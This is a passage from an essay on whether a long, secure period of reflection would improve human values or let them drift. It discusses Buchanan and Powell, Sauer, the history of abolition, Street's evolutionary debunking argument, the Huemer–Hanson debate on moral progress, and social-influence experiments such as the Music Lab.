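Danger may affect reasoning as well as sympathy. Buchanan and Powell cite research linking exclusive attitudes to dogmatism and fear of uncertainty, which make people less willing to notice contradictions in their own moral views. Wei Dai suspected instead that people reason well only under competitive pressure. Both could be right, because fear of attack may affect reasoning differently from fear of losing customers.

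### How the gains are lost

Buchanan and Powell call inclusive morality a luxury good, meaning that it is likely to be widespread and stable only in very favorable conditions. They do not expect the trend toward inclusion to continue by itself, and write that it is not inevitable "or perhaps even probable".

The gains can disappear if harsh conditions return, or if enough people believe they have returned. Buchanan and Powell suggest that evolution biased people toward false alarms, because for early humans trusting a dangerous stranger could be fatal, while avoiding a harmless one meant only a missed trade. People therefore readily conclude that a whole group is violent when one of its members is, and ambitious leaders can exploit this. The targeted group may live in the same society, so a civilization with no foreign enemies could still divide.

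People who come to limit moral concern to their own group can still use moral arguments. In Nazi Germany, a manual told schoolteachers to teach the Golden Rule but to explain that it applied only to "racial comrades". In a later book, *Our Moral Fate*, Buchanan adds that tribalistic people brand their opponents as incapable of reasoning, and so refuse to exchange reasons with them as equals.

Eugenics is a harder case for optimists, because it flourished in some of the richest and safest countries. American states sterilized about 60,000 people under eugenic laws. Eugenicists argued that charity and public welfare were protecting people with bad heredity from natural selection, and that civilization would decay unless someone intervened. Buchanan and Powell treat this warning as a false alarm that affected people's values the way a real threat would.

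Eugenicists, like people who worry about cultural drift, predicted that weaker selection would cause decline. This uncomfortable resemblance does not refute Hanson, who is concerned with cultures, not heredity. But it suggests that warnings about lost selection could frighten people into narrowing their concern for others.

A protected reflection period would be materially secure by definition, so inclusive norms would not fade for lack of wealth unless that security failed. Large families could make it fail, because the long reflection would postpone settling space and leave little room for population growth. If every couple raised four children, ten billion people would become about ten trillion in ten generations, and scarcity would return long before then. The security that protects other values would therefore depend on the norm for family size not drifting far.

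### Removing a distortion is not enough

Even if fear distorts people's values, removing it would not necessarily improve them. Something else would also have to move people toward better values, just as the Earth's magnetic field turns a compass needle north once a nearby magnet is taken away.

The model of values as a point on a line gives the same result, again with invented numbers. Suppose that threat is the only force on values and pulls them, with a strength of 0.05, toward a point six units from the correct ones. The expected squared error is 46 in the long run. If the threat disappears and no other force acts, the error grows by 1 each century and reaches 146 after a hundred centuries. Removing the threat helps only if another force pulls values toward the correct ones. For example, if argument does this with the same strength as the threat, removing the threat lowers the long-run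 error from 14 to 10.

Buchanan and Powell accept that favorable conditions make inclusion possible but don't guarantee it. They suggest that the additional force is "open-ended normativity", the capacity to examine the norms one follows, revise them and act on the revised norms, even when doing so reduces one's own reproduction.

They argue for its importance by ruling out other explanations. Many people now accept duties to animals, to foreigners and to severely disabled people who can neither repay nor threaten them. We would not expect natural selection to favor such sacrifices. These duties are also not an automatic side effect of older abilities such as empathy and norm-following, because people had those abilities for tens of thousands of years before inclusive morality became common. Copying biases can explain why people adopt a norm that is already popular or prestigious, but not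 how the norm first became popular or prestigious.

Buchanan and Powell conclude that reflection must have played a part. This is plausible, but they argue by elimination, which does not explain how reflection works. In a review of *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, the philosopher Allan Gibbard agrees that moral judgments influence social change, but points out that people who examine their norms could also change them for the worse. He asks why some moral thoughts seem convincing and others do not.

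Gibbard thinks that a substantial part of the answer must be the power of the question "How would you feel if it were done to you?" Asking it moves values toward concern for anyone whose position people can imagine. It helps much less when a couple is choosing between two children and four, because if they stop at two, the third and fourth children will never exist to mind. So even if the question corrects how people treat outsiders, fashion may still decide many of the long reflection's questions.

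Michael Brownstein and Daniel Kelly (2019), in their review of *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, find the book's theory too intellectual. They note that theories of cultural evolution already include deliberate reasoning as "guided variation", a source of new norms that other cultural processes then filter. On this account, even excellent moral reasoning may not improve a society if those processes select for something else.

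Brownstein and Kelly also doubt that wider concern is always a net gain. They cite a study of more than 1.5 million people in 166 nations, which found that close social relationships are almost necessary for being very happy. The markets and large institutions that helped spread inclusive values may have weakened the communities where such relationships form.

Buchanan and Powell's theory conflicts with premise 7, which holds that selection between cultures either favors correct values or keeps people reasoning well. If fierce rivalry makes people less inclusive and more dogmatic, it does neither. That would show that safety need not harm people's values. To show that a long safe period would improve them, optimists must also deny premise 5, which holds that no other corrective force would be strong enough.

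### Institutions that keep gains

The philosopher Hanno Sauer denies premise 5 in *Moral Teleology* (2023). He complains that Buchanan and Powell explain why moral concern contracts better than they explain why it expands. He argues that "social change is biased in favor of moral improvement", though with no guarantee and no final state of perfection. Sauer doesn't think this requires moral facts independent of human minds. Improvement, for him, includes greater well-being, freedom and equality, fewer harmful norms and less need for harsh punishment.

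Each generation copies its norms imperfectly from the one before. Some of the changes are random, but Sauer argues that people also tend to keep and spread norms that make more of them better off or treat them more fairly. Institutions such as courts and schools then preserve each gain so that the next generation can build on it. Even a small bias toward such norms could add up over time.

Sauer names several mechanisms that produce gains. He does not discuss the long reflection, so the last column of the table is an attempt to apply his ideas to it.

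| Mechanism | How it could improve norms | In a safe, unified civilization |
|---|---|---|
| Larger groups and new technology | Strangers need acceptable terms for cooperation, and household appliances free women's time | Weaker if growth stops |
| Decline of unquestioned tradition | People have to give one another reasons for norms | Could continue |
| New knowledge | Research discredits false beliefs about group differences | Continues if research does |
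| Social movements | Excluded people demand rights | Depends on their leverage |
| Experiments in living | People see that an unfamiliar way of life works | Needs communities that differ |

One of Sauer's examples is the law of the German town of Magdeburg. By 1038 other towns, inspired by Magdeburg's success, had begun to copy its laws, and over the next several centuries more than 80 adopted its charter and civil institutions. Under Magdeburg Law, a father was no longer liable for a murder committed by his son. Sauer argues that punishing only the culprit is fairer and deters crime better, so towns with this rule became better places to live.

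The example partly answers Hanson, because a shared legal norm spread without requiring the towns that lacked it to die out. But people could copy Magdeburg's laws only because towns had different laws, so Sauer's mechanism would work best in a safe civilization that deliberately stayed diverse.

Sauer is less convincing when he argues that social movements improve society on balance because the failures change little and the successes have lasting effects. Fascism and eugenics were also social movements, and their lasting effects were harmful. Moving to a better place can also reward injustice. In the early nineteenth century, American planters moved west to Alabama and Mississippi because slave-grown cotton could make them rich, and they forced enslaved people to go with them. When selection favors whatever attracts people, the results depend on who is free to choose.

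The historical record is also short. Sauer concedes that there was little moral progress for most of human history, and suggests that progress comes in bursts that start slowly, accelerate and level off. His evidence for the latest burst includes the shift toward liberal values in Ronald Inglehart's surveys. The philosopher Michael Huemer draws conclusions about moral truth from the same trend. But one burst is weak evidence of a steady pressure that would last ten thousand years. Betselot Wondimu's *Beyond progress vs. regress* (2026) adds that how social change appears depends on the time frame, the assumed trajectory and the direction the observer prefers.

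Sauer has a reasonable answer to the charge that people call the present better only because they judge it by present standards. He compares moral change to a society of chess players who gradually adopt some of the rules of poker because chess served many of them badly. If people changed their norms by learning from problems they already recognized, later standards have some authority over earlier ones. Whether they did has to be settled case by case.

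### What ended slavery

Buchanan and Powell use abolition to show what moral reflection can do in favorable conditions. Sauer, following the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, gives more credit to protest and practical experiment. Historians also dispute how much economic interest and war contributed.

Argument alone achieved little for a long time. Anderson describes defenders of slavery as having an answer to every comparison. They answered objections to chains by pointing to similar practices in the military, and objections to violence by saying that people beat children too. Evidence was harder to dismiss. Buchanan and Powell describe how British abolitionists arranged speaking tours and publications by formerly enslaved Africans, whose public reasoning contradicted the claim that Africans could not reason.

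In *Moral Capital* (2006), Christopher Leslie Brown asks why Britons organized against slavery in the 1780s when many had disapproved of it much earlier. He argues that the American Revolution, in which each side accused the other of hypocrisy about liberty, made opposing slavery a way to earn moral prestige. This looks partly like fashion, since prestige can spread almost any norm. But the arguments affected which position could earn prestige, as campaigners could hardly have proved their virtue by defending the slave trade.

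Organized campaigning turned disapproval into political pressure. Abolitionists circulated drawings of conditions on slave ships and gave clergymen ready-made sermons. In 1792 Parliament received 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures, and the House of Commons voted to end the slave trade gradually. The House of Lords delayed the measure. War with revolutionary France began the next year, and fear of radicals silenced the campaign for about a decade, much as Buchanan and Powell's theory would predict.

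Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807, while Britain was still fighting Napoleon. In 1806, abolitionists had won a ban on supplying enslaved people to foreign colonies by presenting it as a way to hurt Britain's enemies. Buchanan and Powell stress that Britain was more prosperous and physically secure than ever before. That may have been true of daily life at home, but abolition evidently did not require freedom from foreign threats.

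Historians disagree most about the role of economic interest in British abolition. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain turned against slavery once its Caribbean colonies had lost their economic importance. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave system was still valuable and growing when Parliament voted to abolish the slave trade in 1807. Many historians now agree that long-term decline cannot explain that vote, although David Ryden (2009) argues that overproduction and falling sugar prices had weakened the planters just beforehand.

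Economic interests shaped the terms of abolition. When Parliament ended slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it paid the owners £20 million and gave the enslaved people nothing. It also required most of the people it freed to work for their former owners as largely unpaid "apprentices", a system that lasted until 1838.

Jamaica's sugar output fell by about half within a decade or so of emancipation, while Cuban planters expanded production with enslaved labor. This is evidence against Sauer's suggestion that free workers in Jamaica helped the antislavery cause by showing that sugar plantations could succeed without slavery. Drescher's *The Mighty Experiment* (2002) describes how badly the outcome disappointed British hopes that free labor would prove cheaper. Britain still did not restore slavery, and its willingness to keep a costly norm is better evidence of a moral corrective force than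 a profitable experiment would have been.

In several places, revolt and war decided whether slavery ended. Enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue revolted in 1791, and France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794. Napoleon reversed this in 1802. The people of Saint-Domingue defeated his army and founded Haiti, but slavery in France's other Caribbean colonies lasted until 1848. In Jamaica, as many as 60,000 enslaved people joined a revolt at the end of 1831. The revolt and the colonists' brutal suppression of it increased the pressure on Parliament to abolish slavery.

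In the United States, decades of argument failed to persuade rich, well-educated slaveholders to give up slavery. Their wealth did not make them all feel secure, since many lived in fear of revolt. Slavery ended with a civil war in which about 200,000 Black soldiers and sailors fought for the Union. About four million people became free.

Abolition therefore can't be explained simply by safe people reasoning their way to better values. In Britain, campaigners could win over voters who lived far from the plantations, but where slaveholders controlled the government, abolition usually took force. War didn't reliably end slavery either, since Napoleon used it to restore slavery, and rival European empires had spent centuries expanding the slave system.

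### Hearing people who have no power

If excluded people often have to force others to listen, a very secure society might stop listening. Sauer, again drawing on Anderson, says appeals to pity were fragile and enslaved people gained more by resisting and demanding respect. A government strong enough to prevent irreversible actions for ten thousand years could probably withstand most strikes and riots. Excluded people would keep some leverage if they could vote or if others depended on their work, but peace alone would not give them either.

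The philosopher Philip Kitcher argues that rich societies have a practical reason to consider the poor, because technology increasingly allows the poor to retaliate. Buchanan and Powell doubt this, replying that the costs of global inequality fall mostly on the poor and that animals, which cannot retaliate, have still gained legal protection. They find the protection of animals especially encouraging because the demand for it came entirely from outside the group that benefits.

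The protection is limited, though. People still kill roughly 80 billion land animals a year for food, many of which spend their lives in factory farms. Concern can evidently spread without pressure from those who need it, but it has so far changed practices much less where changing them would be expensive. Like animals, future people cannot petition or rebel, and a civilization in a protected reflection period would decide how many of them there should be.

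## Whether competition or security leads toward correct values

Critics of a long pause often observe that a norm no longer helps a society survive and conclude that the norm is mistaken. That conclusion needs a further argument. The philosopher G. E. Moore made the general point in 1903 that someone can agree that one way of life is more evolved than another and still sensibly ask whether it is better.

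Moore's question shows that "adaptive" and "good" differ in meaning, though the same values might still be both. Whether they are depends on what makes values correct, which could be independent moral facts, ideal reflection or nothing beyond the values people already have.

### If there are moral facts

Moral realists think some moral claims are true independently of anyone's opinion, much as claims about planets are. Sharon Street argued in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) that evolution makes this hard to believe. Parents who felt a strong reason to care for their children left more descendants than parents who didn't, so nearly everyone now feels that reason. Street thinks natural selection influenced most basic human values in this way, and she asks realists how that influence relates to the moral facts.

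Realists could answer that there is no relation between selection and correct values. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides decide the boat's course. The boat might arrive, but only by remarkable luck.

Or they could answer that our ancestors had more children because they perceived moral truths. Street thinks this is poor science. A mother's conviction that she must feed her baby gets the baby fed whether or not it is true, so biologists can explain the conviction without assuming that it is true. Beliefs about lions are different, because fleeing from lions helps people survive only if the lions are real.

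Thinking harder may not solve the problem. People test each moral judgment against their others, and Street argues that selection influenced those too. Ten thousand years of reflection could therefore make a civilization's values more consistent without bringing them closer to the moral facts. Street concludes that no such facts exist, and that value depends on what valuing creatures care about.

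Street writes mainly about genes, but her argument extends easily to cultures. A rule that helps a village outgrow its neighbors will spread whether or not the rule is just. If selection between cultures never tracked moral truth, a civilization that escapes that selection loses no moral guide, and though its values may drift, nobody had reason to think they were correct to begin with.

Realists have several replies, which differ in what they imply about drift. David Enoch suggests that survival is at least somewhat good. On his account, selection made people value survival, so their values partly match the moral facts even though nobody perceived those facts. Street objects that this assumes a moral truth in order to defend our knowledge of moral truths. If Enoch is right, selection pulls values toward the correct ones, but only roughly. His view would count against a norm that slowly depopulates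 the world, but it would give little guidance on whether having two children is better than having three.

*Morality and evolution 2* (2014) summarizes Kim Sterelny and Ben Fraser's view that moral truths are truths about human cooperation and the practices that support it. People who can cooperate benefit from it, so selection can favor those who get such truths right. Competition can therefore help people discover moral truths, but a group whose members cooperate well may still attack its neighbors. People may learn through competition how to treat their partners without learning who should count as a partner. Sterelny and Fraser's moral facts also depend on human social life, so their realism is more modest than the kind Street attacks.

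According to Cofnas's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs* (2020), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer accept much of Street's case and agree that evolution discredits most of commonsense morality. They make an exception for universal benevolence, the principle that everyone has a reason to promote the good of all sentient beings impartially. Natural selection would hardly favor caring as much about strangers as about one's own children, so they think people must have reached this principle by reason. On their view, competition leads people away from the moral belief they have most reason to trust, and safety could only help them hold it.

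Cofnas replies that every evolutionary explanation of a moral belief is at best a story about how the belief could have arisen. If such stories are enough to discredit ordinary morality, then a plausible story about the origin of belief in universal benevolence would discredit that belief too, and Cofnas offers one.

Cofnas also explains how selection could have tracked moral truth. Drawing on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, he argues that majorities in early human bands deliberately made rules for the common good and punished anyone who broke them. If the rule makers had discovered moral truths by reasoning, people inclined to obey those truths would have left more descendants, and the human conscience would have evolved to match. Cofnas doubts that this happened, because he thinks the history can be explained without moral facts. Even if it did happen, people made the discoveries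 by reasoning, and selection only preserved them. People in a safe civilization could keep making such discoveries as long as they still reasoned well.

### Does history point to moral facts?

Michael Huemer thinks the historical record supports moral realism. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), he argues that humanity is becoming more liberal because liberalism is objectively correct. By liberalism he means recognizing people as moral equals, respecting individual dignity, and opposing gratuitous coercion and violence. He says attitudes in nearly every society have moved this way for centuries on slavery, war, torture, execution, women's suffrage and much else.

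Genes can't have changed fast enough to explain this. Huemer thinks purely cultural explanations also fail, because they need a separate cause for each issue and a large coincidence for the changes to go in the same direction. If people can perceive moral facts, however dimly, their views should gradually converge on them. He adds that reformers, who see past the norms of their day, tend to have more influence than other people.

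If Huemer is right, premise 5 of the drift argument is probably false, because something other than the death of cultures has been correcting values, and has done so fastest in the last two centuries, when many societies became rich and secure.

Hanson replied in *Testing Moral Progress* that moral learning should also produce other patterns. Beliefs should change fastest when people get the most relevant information. People also know roughly what foreigners believe and should learn from them, so learning might explain the world's average opinion but not why countries differ so much at any one time. And a rational person who could foresee which way her mind would change would change it now, so her expectations should move unpredictably, whereas Huemer describes a steady trend.

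This last test is too strict. Suppose many people are undecided about a true moral claim, and each receives independent hints that are correct 60 percent of the time. None of them can predict which way her own opinion will move, but average confidence in the claim rises from 50 percent to 52 after one hint and to about 54 after two, because correct hints outnumber misleading ones. A historian would see a steady trend produced entirely by learning. Hanson could answer that people who noticed the trend should have immediately adopted the view it was heading toward, but few people treat their grandchildren's likely opinions as evidence.

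Hanson's own explanation is stronger. In statistical studies of national values, one of the two main factors closely follows average wealth. Richer nations score higher on it, nations' scores rise as they grow richer, and unusually large jumps in wealth bring unusually large jumps in the score. Yet richer people within a nation don't hold these values more than their poorer neighbors. Hanson compares this to saving, which rises with wealth among individuals but not among countries. He concludes that wealth changes the values of whole societies, and that this accounts for most of what Huemer wants to explain.

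Realists could reply that wealth helps people learn. Rich countries also know more about germs, which is no reason to doubt that germs exist. But a doctor can show a skeptic germs under a microscope, and Huemer has no similar way to show that liberal societies have perceived moral truths. Without such a demonstration, the trend fits Hanson's explanation at least as well as Huemer's. Hanson also doubts that opinions have converged at all, since everyone's opinions can change without becoming more alike.

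Scott Alexander's *Contra Huemer On Morals* is a dialogue in which Achitophel defends Huemer. Berenice answers that important men in France, Russia, China and Nigeria all wear ties, which does not make ties the objectively correct fashion. Those countries copied the custom, as India copied parliamentary democracy from Britain. Copying makes such agreement much weaker evidence. If ten societies changed independently, each with an even chance of becoming more or less liberal, all ten would become more liberal about one time in a thousand. If nine of them copied the tenth, it would happen half the time.

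Berenice adds that an observer in 1750 would have seen three centuries of growing colonization and might have declared colonialism a moral truth. She then offers causes for the liberal trend that have nothing to do with perceiving moral facts. One is that there is less disease, which had made people wary of strangers and preoccupied with purity. Another is a difference in temptation: White Southerners could get rich by growing cotton with slave labor, so they developed a morality that excused slavery, while Northerners had much less to gain. She expects people to suddenly start respecting animals once somebody invents cheap artificial meat.

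These explanations are almost too easy to produce. Achitophel points out that he could tell the opposite story, in which people who never meet anyone starving stop caring about suffering, while new plagues make them obsessed with purity. Berenice has no real answer, but she finally suggests that care for others may always have been the motive that would win "all else being equal", and that all else is equal now for the first time. A safe civilization might then become kinder without perceiving any moral facts, though Berenice also thinks people might stop worrying about compassion and fairness if they eliminated poverty.

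*A debunking explanation for moral progress* (Cofnas 2019), which is also a chapter of the thesis, gives the most detailed rival to Huemer's explanation. Cofnas denies that values should diverge if there are no moral facts, a claim antirealists usually accept. He thinks early foragers overthrew domineering leaders and set up egalitarian rules, at least among adult men. Farming then brought back hierarchy, but ordinary people still disliked being abused for their rulers' benefit and resisted whenever they had enough power. On this account, the liberal trend is partly a return to an older way of life, much as Hanson thinks, but people fought for it because it was in their interest.

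The rest of the change came from empathy. As societies suppressed violence, people saw less of it and became more sensitive to it. Cofnas agrees with Buchanan and Powell that fading threats also widen concern, but he argues that this can't explain everything. Men oppressed women because women had less power, not because men mistook them for a hostile tribe carrying disease, and women gained rights largely by demanding them.

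Cofnas argues that neither self-interest nor empathy tracks moral truth, so convergence alone is not evidence for or against moral realism. He admits that some of the psychology is hard to test, but his account explains, without appealing to coincidence, why views on many issues shifted together. Most of these issues involved a large group that wanted better treatment.

Where ordinary people hold power, values about matters such as violence and slavery should drift fairly little, because people will dislike being beaten or enslaved as much in ten thousand years as they do now. That stability would not extend to the treatment of animals or people not yet born, whose protection depends on empathy alone.

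### If correct values are those that survive reflection

When ideal reflection is the standard, the important distinction is between changes that count as learning and changes that count as corruption.

A couple who want two children instead of five because child mortality has fallen have learned something, and their earlier selves would have made the same change had they known it. But if a couple want two because a drug has dulled their affection for children, they haven't learned anything, even if they are perfectly content. Their contentment is weak evidence that they learned anything, because people who have been successfully brainwashed are also content.

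Asking the earlier self isn't enough either, because many of the people in 1500 who would have been horrified by votes for women had false beliefs about what women could do. A better test is whether people would approve of how their values changed if their false beliefs were corrected and they fully understood the change. This settles many cases, but not all. Raising a child, for example, can change what parents care about without any argument persuading them. They have discovered what loving a child is like, but they have also spent years short of sleep with someone who depends on them completely, and it is hard to say which of these changed their priorities.

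Selection between cultures does badly by this test. Conquered people seldom change their values because they have understood something. Usually they die, or their children grow up learning the conqueror's norms. Peaceful rivalry is less brutal, but as Christiano says, competition rewards winning, and what wins may not be what anyone would endorse on reflection. Weaker selection therefore removes a source of corruption in values, but it could still do harm if Wei Dai is right that rivalry keeps people reasoning well.

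Nor is it clear that everyone who reflects well must end in the same place. The philosopher Michael Smith is optimistic about agreement under ideal conditions, and some disagreements would certainly disappear once people knew the facts. Others might not. Consider three claims:

- An animal's pain matters as much as a person's.
- It is wrong to cause great pain for the sake of a small pleasure.
- There is nothing wrong with eating meat from factory farms.

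Anyone who knows what happens on these farms has to give up at least one of the three. A civilization that is surest of the first two will give up factory farming, while one that is surest of the last two may decide that animal pain matters less. Both can resolve the contradiction without getting any facts wrong. More reflection might turn up other considerations that bring them back into agreement, but it might not. In later work, Street accepts that even a Caligula who wants to torture people could be perfectly consistent and well informed.

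Drift is more serious if correct values depend on a people's starting point. Independent moral facts would stay the same as a civilization's values changed, so later generations could still discover them. But if correct values are whatever a people would endorse after ideal reflection, and that depends on where they begin, then drift can change which values are correct. Suppose fashion makes a civilization indifferent to animals in its second millennium. People in the third might reflect flawlessly and endorse that indifference, though their ancestors, reflecting just as well, would have rejected it. The later people would have made no mistake by their own standard, so careful self-examination wouldn't reveal one.

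### If there is no standard beyond present values

If instead no set of values is more correct than another, drift can still be bad by the values people hold now. Someone who hates cruelty wants there to be less of it, so if her descendants become cruel, that is worse by her values, even if not by theirs. Some conclude that drift is harmless in this case because today's values also came from accidents of history, but learning that she might have grown up approving of cruelty doesn't change what she wants.

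How much she loses depends on what her values are about. Many people who want two children don't mind what size of family others choose, so they have no reason to object if nearly everyone has four in the year 9000, provided nobody is forced. But their opposition to torture covers what other people do, including people not yet born. Anyone who values letting each generation decide for itself may even welcome some drift. So we can't tell whether an "arbitrary" change is a loss without knowing which change it is and who minds.

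Drift could also be a loss by nearly everyone's standards if it damaged means as well as ends. A commenter on *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* reads Hanson as saying that a culture will become worse at getting whatever it values, much as an organism is harmed when bad mutations build up. If courts become corrupt and schools stop teaching people to read, people will be worse off whether they want large families or no children.

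Strong competition wouldn't preserve present values either. Hanson argues in *On Evolved Values* that people now have a mess of habits and desires that only indirectly led their ancestors to reproduce. He expects that, with enough further evolution, our descendants will know that they simply value having more descendants, because a plain goal would guide them better through varied and changing surroundings. He calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows.

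Under competitive selection, someone who cares about friendship, music or justice for its own sake would see it survive only where it happened to help people multiply. She has reason to fear drift because she can't predict where it will lead, but she has no reason to want the old selection back, since she would probably dislike the result.

### Hanson's defense of evolved norms

Hanson gives two reasons to respect adaptive values: a lineage must survive to achieve anything, and evolved norms may contain knowledge that individual moral intuition lacks.

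In his October 16, 2026 post "Prefer Evolved To Folk Morality", he begins by observing that individuals often have good reasons to indulge in delusions, such as astrology or belief in a personal destiny. Moral feelings could be like this, since a conviction can comfort its holder or please her friends without being good guidance. A norm that lasted for centuries, by contrast, at least didn't destroy the people who followed it.

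Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* gives an example of hidden knowledge from food preparation. Women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate, wash and boil bitter manioc over several days to remove the cyanide. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness. A clever cook might therefore drop the other steps, and her family would show no signs of poisoning for years.

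Henrich's book worried Alexander, who had earlier called reason an "asymmetric weapon", meaning one that works better for people who are right. Violence is symmetric because it works as well for bad people as for good ones. In *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019), he asks what follows if reason sometimes favors the wrong side. In the manioc case, the cook who wants to save time has the better argument, even though the resulting recipe is worse. If some moral traditions are like the original recipe, a civilization that spends ten thousand years demanding reasons for everything could abandon customs it needs.

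Hanson returns to this theme in *More Fatal Conceits*, which discusses the economist F. A. Hayek. Hayek argued that property, money and markets evolved along with matching morals and use more information than any planner could. Hanson points out that this argument can't rest on evolution alone, because cultural evolution also produced the growth of socialism. Hayek judged capitalism by economic theory and by the wealth of countries that had it. He also thought new knowledge had removed some of the basis for traditional sexual morality, and he accepted that people could use reason to criticize moral rules cautiously and piece by piece.

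Hanson is more pessimistic. He thinks the usual styles of rational analysis over the last few centuries have been "quite inadequate" for changing morals while keeping them adaptive, and that doing better looks quite hard. His claim is about adaptiveness, so it doesn't show that reason is equally bad at finding out whether a custom is cruel. Evolved knowledge can also go out of date, as a norm of having eight children does once nearly all children survive.

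Norms that spread by conquest are a test case for both of Hanson's reasons. According to Cofnas, hierarchical and militaristic farming societies multiplied through competition between groups, and wiped out or absorbed the egalitarian foragers they met. The farmers did not necessarily live better than the foragers. Jared Diamond reported in a 1987 essay that men in Greece and Turkey averaged about 5 feet 9 inches near the end of the Ice Age and 5 feet 3 inches by 3000 BC, after farming had spread. He noted that a hundred malnourished farmers could still outfight one healthy hunter.

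The foragers' fate supports Hanson's first reason, because their way of life, whatever its merits, ended where they could not defend it. But this shows only that a people must be able to survive the dangers it actually faces. A worldwide civilization without rivals doesn't need norms that win wars, though it still needs enough children and working institutions. Surviving can also require people to give up what they wanted to preserve. Foragers who adopted kings and slavery to keep their lineage alive would have lost their equality.

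The argument from hidden knowledge is weaker. A norm that won by conquest may reflect real knowledge about obedience, supply or discipline, but violence works equally well for just and unjust norms, so victory is no evidence that the norm was just. The norm may also have spread only because its holders won for other reasons.

The comparison with physics gives little support to the suggestion, sometimes made by realists, that successful societies are likely to be right about morality too. Cannons miss when they are aimed using a false theory of ballistics, but their accuracy doesn't depend on whether the society firing them is right about who deserves freedom.

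How much deference an evolved norm deserves therefore depends on what would have eliminated it. A family that prepared manioc incorrectly was slowly poisoned, and a village that stored too little grain starved. Everyone still wants to avoid those outcomes, so people have good reason to be careful with customs that passed such tests, even if nobody can explain them. They have much less reason to defer to a custom whose main test was whether its followers could subdue their neighbors.

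Apart from the risk of dying out, the costs of weaker selection between cultures depend on what makes values correct.

| What makes values correct | What weaker selection costs | What it may spare people |
|---|---|---|
| Independent moral facts | No moral guide, unless the facts concern survival or cooperation | Pressure toward values that merely win |
| Endorsement after ideal reflection | Possibly some discipline in reasoning, without which drift may change what later people would endorse | Changes of values by force |
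| Nothing beyond present values | Some protection against decaying institutions, which serve almost any goal | Replacement of present values by a bare desire for descendants |

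## Whether moral attitudes in secure societies follow fashion or reasons

People in Norway or Canada rarely fear famine or invasion, and their moral attitudes have changed a great deal since 1980. Their recent history is the closest thing to evidence about how values would change in a protected reflection period. Chance, fashion, good reasons or growing wealth could have caused the changes, and each would leave a different pattern.

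| Cause of change | Separate groups that start alike | Change over time | Views that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | End up with different views | No steady direction | Any |
| Fashion | Agree only if they copy the same people | Reversals, as admired people drop views that have become common | Whatever admired people hold at the time |
| Reasons | Move the same way | Steady, unless the relevant facts change | Views with better arguments |
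| Wealth | Move the same way if they grow equally rich | Steady while people grow richer | Views that suit comfortable people |

Researchers can easily mistake the effects of wealth and self-interest for the effects of reasons. Suppose couples in ten countries, without copying one another, go from wanting five children to wanting two. They may all have concluded that parents owe each child more attention, or they may all have gained state pensions and stopped needing children to support them in old age. The trend would look the same either way. To tell the explanations apart, researchers need to compare equally rich countries that differ in other ways, or issues on which the arguments differ in strength.

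### Songs in parallel worlds

Nobody can rerun history to check whether a society would make the same choices again. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, avoided this problem in an experiment known as the Music Lab by building a small market that they could run many times.

Researchers let 14,341 people, most of them recruits from a website for teenagers, listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. A fifth chose without knowing what others had downloaded. The researchers divided the rest among eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people, where each person could see how often earlier members of the same world had downloaded each song. They ran the experiment twice, with different participants. In the first run the songs appeared in random order, and in the second each world's most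 popular songs appeared at the top.

When people could see one another's choices, popular songs became more popular and unpopular songs less popular. A song's success also varied more from world to world than it did between random halves of the group that chose alone. Both effects were stronger in the second run, where popularity was more prominent. Salganik and colleagues found that the songs people liked best when choosing alone rarely did badly and the ones they liked least rarely did well, but the rest could end up almost anywhere in the rankings. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown" by 52metro, which ranked 26th among people who chose alone, first in one world and 40th in another.

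The typical participant listened to one song and downloaded none. Download counts could therefore have a large effect just by influencing which song people chose to hear. Moral arguments may also need luck to spread, since a good one has little effect if nobody prominent repeats it.

The experiment shows that a group can end up with favorites its members would not have picked independently, and that a similar group would have ended up with different ones. It does not show that bad songs beat good ones, because its only measure of quality was what people chose alone.

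### Do crowds correct themselves?

An accident matters less if people later undo it. Salganik and Watts tested this in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008) by showing 12,207 participants false download counts that made the least popular songs look like the most popular. For most songs the false popularity became real, but the very best songs regained their popularity in the long run.

Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, worked out when a worse option can stay ahead. Call it A. It keeps its lead only if

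chance that the next person chooses A ≥ share of earlier people who chose A

Suppose only 15 percent of people would choose A on their own, but by luck 95 percent of the early choosers did. If later people give equal weight to their own taste and to the crowd, 55 percent of them will choose A. A's overall share then falls, so the next people feel less pressure to choose it, and the share keeps falling.

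Most experiments seem to work this way. In Solomon Asch's studies of the 1950s, people compared the lengths of lines after hearing several actors all give the same wrong answer. They repeated it 37 percent of the time, which is evidence of strong social pressure, but they still disagreed with the group most of the time. When one other person gave the right answer, the figure dropped to 9 percent. Van de Rijt also found that popularity in the Music Lab was still moving toward quality when the experiment stopped. In a longer experiment he then ran himself, the better option won every trial.

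Conformity can be strong enough to prevent such recovery. When young people adopt the majority view among the adults they ask, as in the earlier example of family norms, a norm's early lead grows whether or not the norm is good. Van de Rijt also set aside cases where people punish dissenters or never hear of the less popular option. Both are common in moral life, so his optimistic result applies to morals only where people can disagree safely and know the alternatives.

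### Politics in parallel worlds

Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, used ten parallel worlds to study political opinions. They asked American Democrats and Republicans whether they agreed with 20 statements, on subjects such as robot lawyers, licenses for jurors and a ban on cryptocurrencies. They had looked for statements on which people had few settled opinions. In two worlds, people answered alone. In the other eight, the color of the font, red or blue, showed which party's members had so far been more likely to agree.

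Democrats and Republicans who answered alone did not differ significantly on any statement. The average gap between them was about 8–10 percentage points, and social influence widened it to 21–29. In one world, Democrats came to favor robot lawyers and licensed jurors while Republicans opposed both. A commentator in that world could probably have given reasons why the two opinions belonged together, even though social influence had produced the pairing.

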